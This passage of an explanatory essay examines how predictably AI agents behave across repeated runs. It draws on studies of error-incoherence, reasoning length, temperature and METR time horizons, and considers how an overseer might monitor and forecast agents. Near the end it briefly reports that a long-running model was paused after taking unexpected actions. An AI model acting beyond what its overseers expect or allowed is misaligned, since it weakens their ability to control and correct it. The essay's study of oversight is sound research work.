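Developers can often set a reasoning budget, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. But when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, its error-incoherence was much higher.

These results are compatible because a budget applies to every run, while the length of a particular run may depend on how much difficulty the model has with it. Giving a whole class an extra hour for an exam may improve the marks, but the students still writing at the end may be the ones who kept changing their answers. A larger budget may give a model more chance to correct itself. Hägele and colleagues think this explanation is likely, although the companies don't publish how their budgets work. An unusually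 long run may be a sign that the model has tried several approaches without settling on one.

The finding about long runs, which supporters of short planning horizons might cite, doesn't show that an overseer could make an agent more consistent by stopping it sooner. If she cut off the long runs, the model would have to answer while still undecided, and the results for budgets suggest that this could make its errors slightly less consistent. She could instead treat length as a warning sign and check a run more carefully when it goes on longer than similar ones.

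Averaging several attempts is a more dependable way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. For the second model in the table above, averaging four answers would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. Averaging is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, because actions it has already taken, such as sending an email, can't be averaged.

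### Criticisms of the measure

The online critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects most strongly to the word "incoherence". In everyday language the word suggests a confused agent that can't pursue a goal, but the paper's measure covers only how errors divide between bias and variance. By that measure, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is almost completely incoherent, although it almost never fails, while a broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The critique also points out that in most experiments on model size, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones, and argues that none of the results support conclusions about superintelligent systems.

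One of the researchers agreed with some of this and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. He distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from how similar its errors are within a single run. The team has since revised its summary of the research, which now refers to error incoherence and calls the effect of long tasks its most robust finding. Even according to the critique, the paper could fairly have reported a result about task length.

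That result still has more than one possible explanation. Comparing runs within each question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not every effect of length. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The format of the questions would then make answers from longer runs more scattered, whichever model was answering.

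The relationship between reasoning length and accuracy also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy in some models, including DeepSeek's R1, but had almost no relationship with accuracy in others. It describes the extra reasoning in the second group as idle. An overseer who watches for long runs would first have to find out which kind of model she has.

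Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on models from 2026, though other researchers have used different methods to measure how consistently more recent agents behave.

### Running the same agent again

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches in a collection of documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per ten runs, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Runs varied more on questions that took more steps, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 depending on the model. This agrees with Hägele and colleagues' findings, though one would expect some correlation anyway, because a longer sequence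 has more places where two runs can differ.

When different models are compared, however, the one with longer runs can be more consistent. Mehta also ran the four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Claude took about 53 steps on average and GPT-5 about 11, yet the number of steps varied less between Claude's runs (by 18 per cent of the average, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-5). An overseer would have been wrong to expect Claude to be less consistent than GPT-5 because its runs were longer.

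Mehta's results also suggest that agents make many of their errors consistently. On the document questions, 61 per cent of Claude's errors came on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 25 per cent of Llama's. Taking a majority vote among three runs therefore raised accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points for any model. Mehta thinks an early wrong action often commits an agent to the wrong path. However, about 30 per cent of the consistent errors on the hardest questions were correct answers that the automatic scoring rejected because the wording was slightly different.

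Developers can reduce some of this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. In a smaller test with 20 questions, Claude and Gemini followed the same sequence in all five runs at a temperature of 0, but Llama averaged 2.3 different sequences. Accuracy hardly changed. An overseer who can choose the temperature might therefore make some agents much easier to forecast with little loss of accuracy and without changing how long they deliberate.

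How well an overseer can forecast an agent's behaviour also depends on how much detail she needs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times on each of 19 simulated office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up the sender and scheduling a meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order in which an agent used its tools and 0.69 for the details it gave them, such as dates and search terms. The final messages were identical less than 5 per cent of the time. The research leader might therefore be fairly sure that her software secretary will look up a contact and then write an email, without knowing what the email will say.

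In Yagubyan's study, the differences in detail did not predict whether an agent completed its task, but unclear requests made the details much less consistent (0.52, against 0.72 for clear ones). This is useful to an overseer, who can usually rewrite a request more easily than she can change a model. Yagubyan also found that 60 per cent of the runs that diverged did so within the first two steps, and suggests monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so runs had little opportunity to diverge later.

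### Newer models aren't reliably more consistent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general tasks that required tools such as a web browser, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. An agent that succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs on a task has an outcome consistency of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04.

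Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. If that is right, an agent may become harder to forecast because it has more good options, even if its planning hasn't got worse.

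On the general tasks, some models' outcomes became more consistent as difficulty rose, while others' became less so. Consistency can rise with difficulty because an agent that fails every hard task is perfectly consistent. But most models' use of computation and money became less predictable on complex tasks, so an overseer may find it hard to forecast even how long a run will take.

An agent's average success rate can stay steady across runs even when its individual results are unpredictable. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, researchers ran the whole test three times with two recent models. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. But an agent with an even chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, and nobody could predict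 its result on any one task better than by guessing.

How runs differ also matters. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the screens in cars by operating their menus. Its developers ran six tests five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the test that needed the most interactions had the most varied results. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error. When the agent reached a verdict, it was the same each time. Six tests are too few for a general conclusion, but an overseer might prepare very differently for an agent that sometimes doesn't finish than for one that sometimes does the opposite of what it did before.

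### Longer tasks

AI agents now work on much longer tasks than those in most of these studies. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest time horizon METR's tasks could reliably measure.

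Models could hardly have improved this much if every extra step added uncorrected drift. But a time horizon measures success, not consistency. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length might always complete the same half and always fail the rest, or it might have an even chance on each task. An overseer who had seen one run of each task could forecast every outcome in the first case but could only guess in the second. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure, the model would score 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, though its time horizon would be the same in both.

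The horizon is also much shorter if an overseer needs the agent to succeed more than half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would imply a horizon of nearly four hours at 80 per cent. The estimates are very uncertain, but the 70-minute figure suggests that the model fails at some short tasks for reasons other than their length.

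Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people needed. An overseer therefore can't assume that a tenfold increase in task length adds the same risk whatever the starting length.

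In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. Models also designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks give too favourable a picture, because the length of real research task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Hägele and colleagues also needed tasks with a clear correct result to measure bias, so their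 findings may not apply to the open-ended work that overseers find hardest to check.

In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after it took unexpected actions. An unexpected action can still be consistent. If a model would do the same thing every time in those circumstances, its overseer can learn to expect it from one incident. If it would do so only once in 50 runs, the overseer would need many runs to find that out, and 50 day-long runs would take 50 days on one machine.
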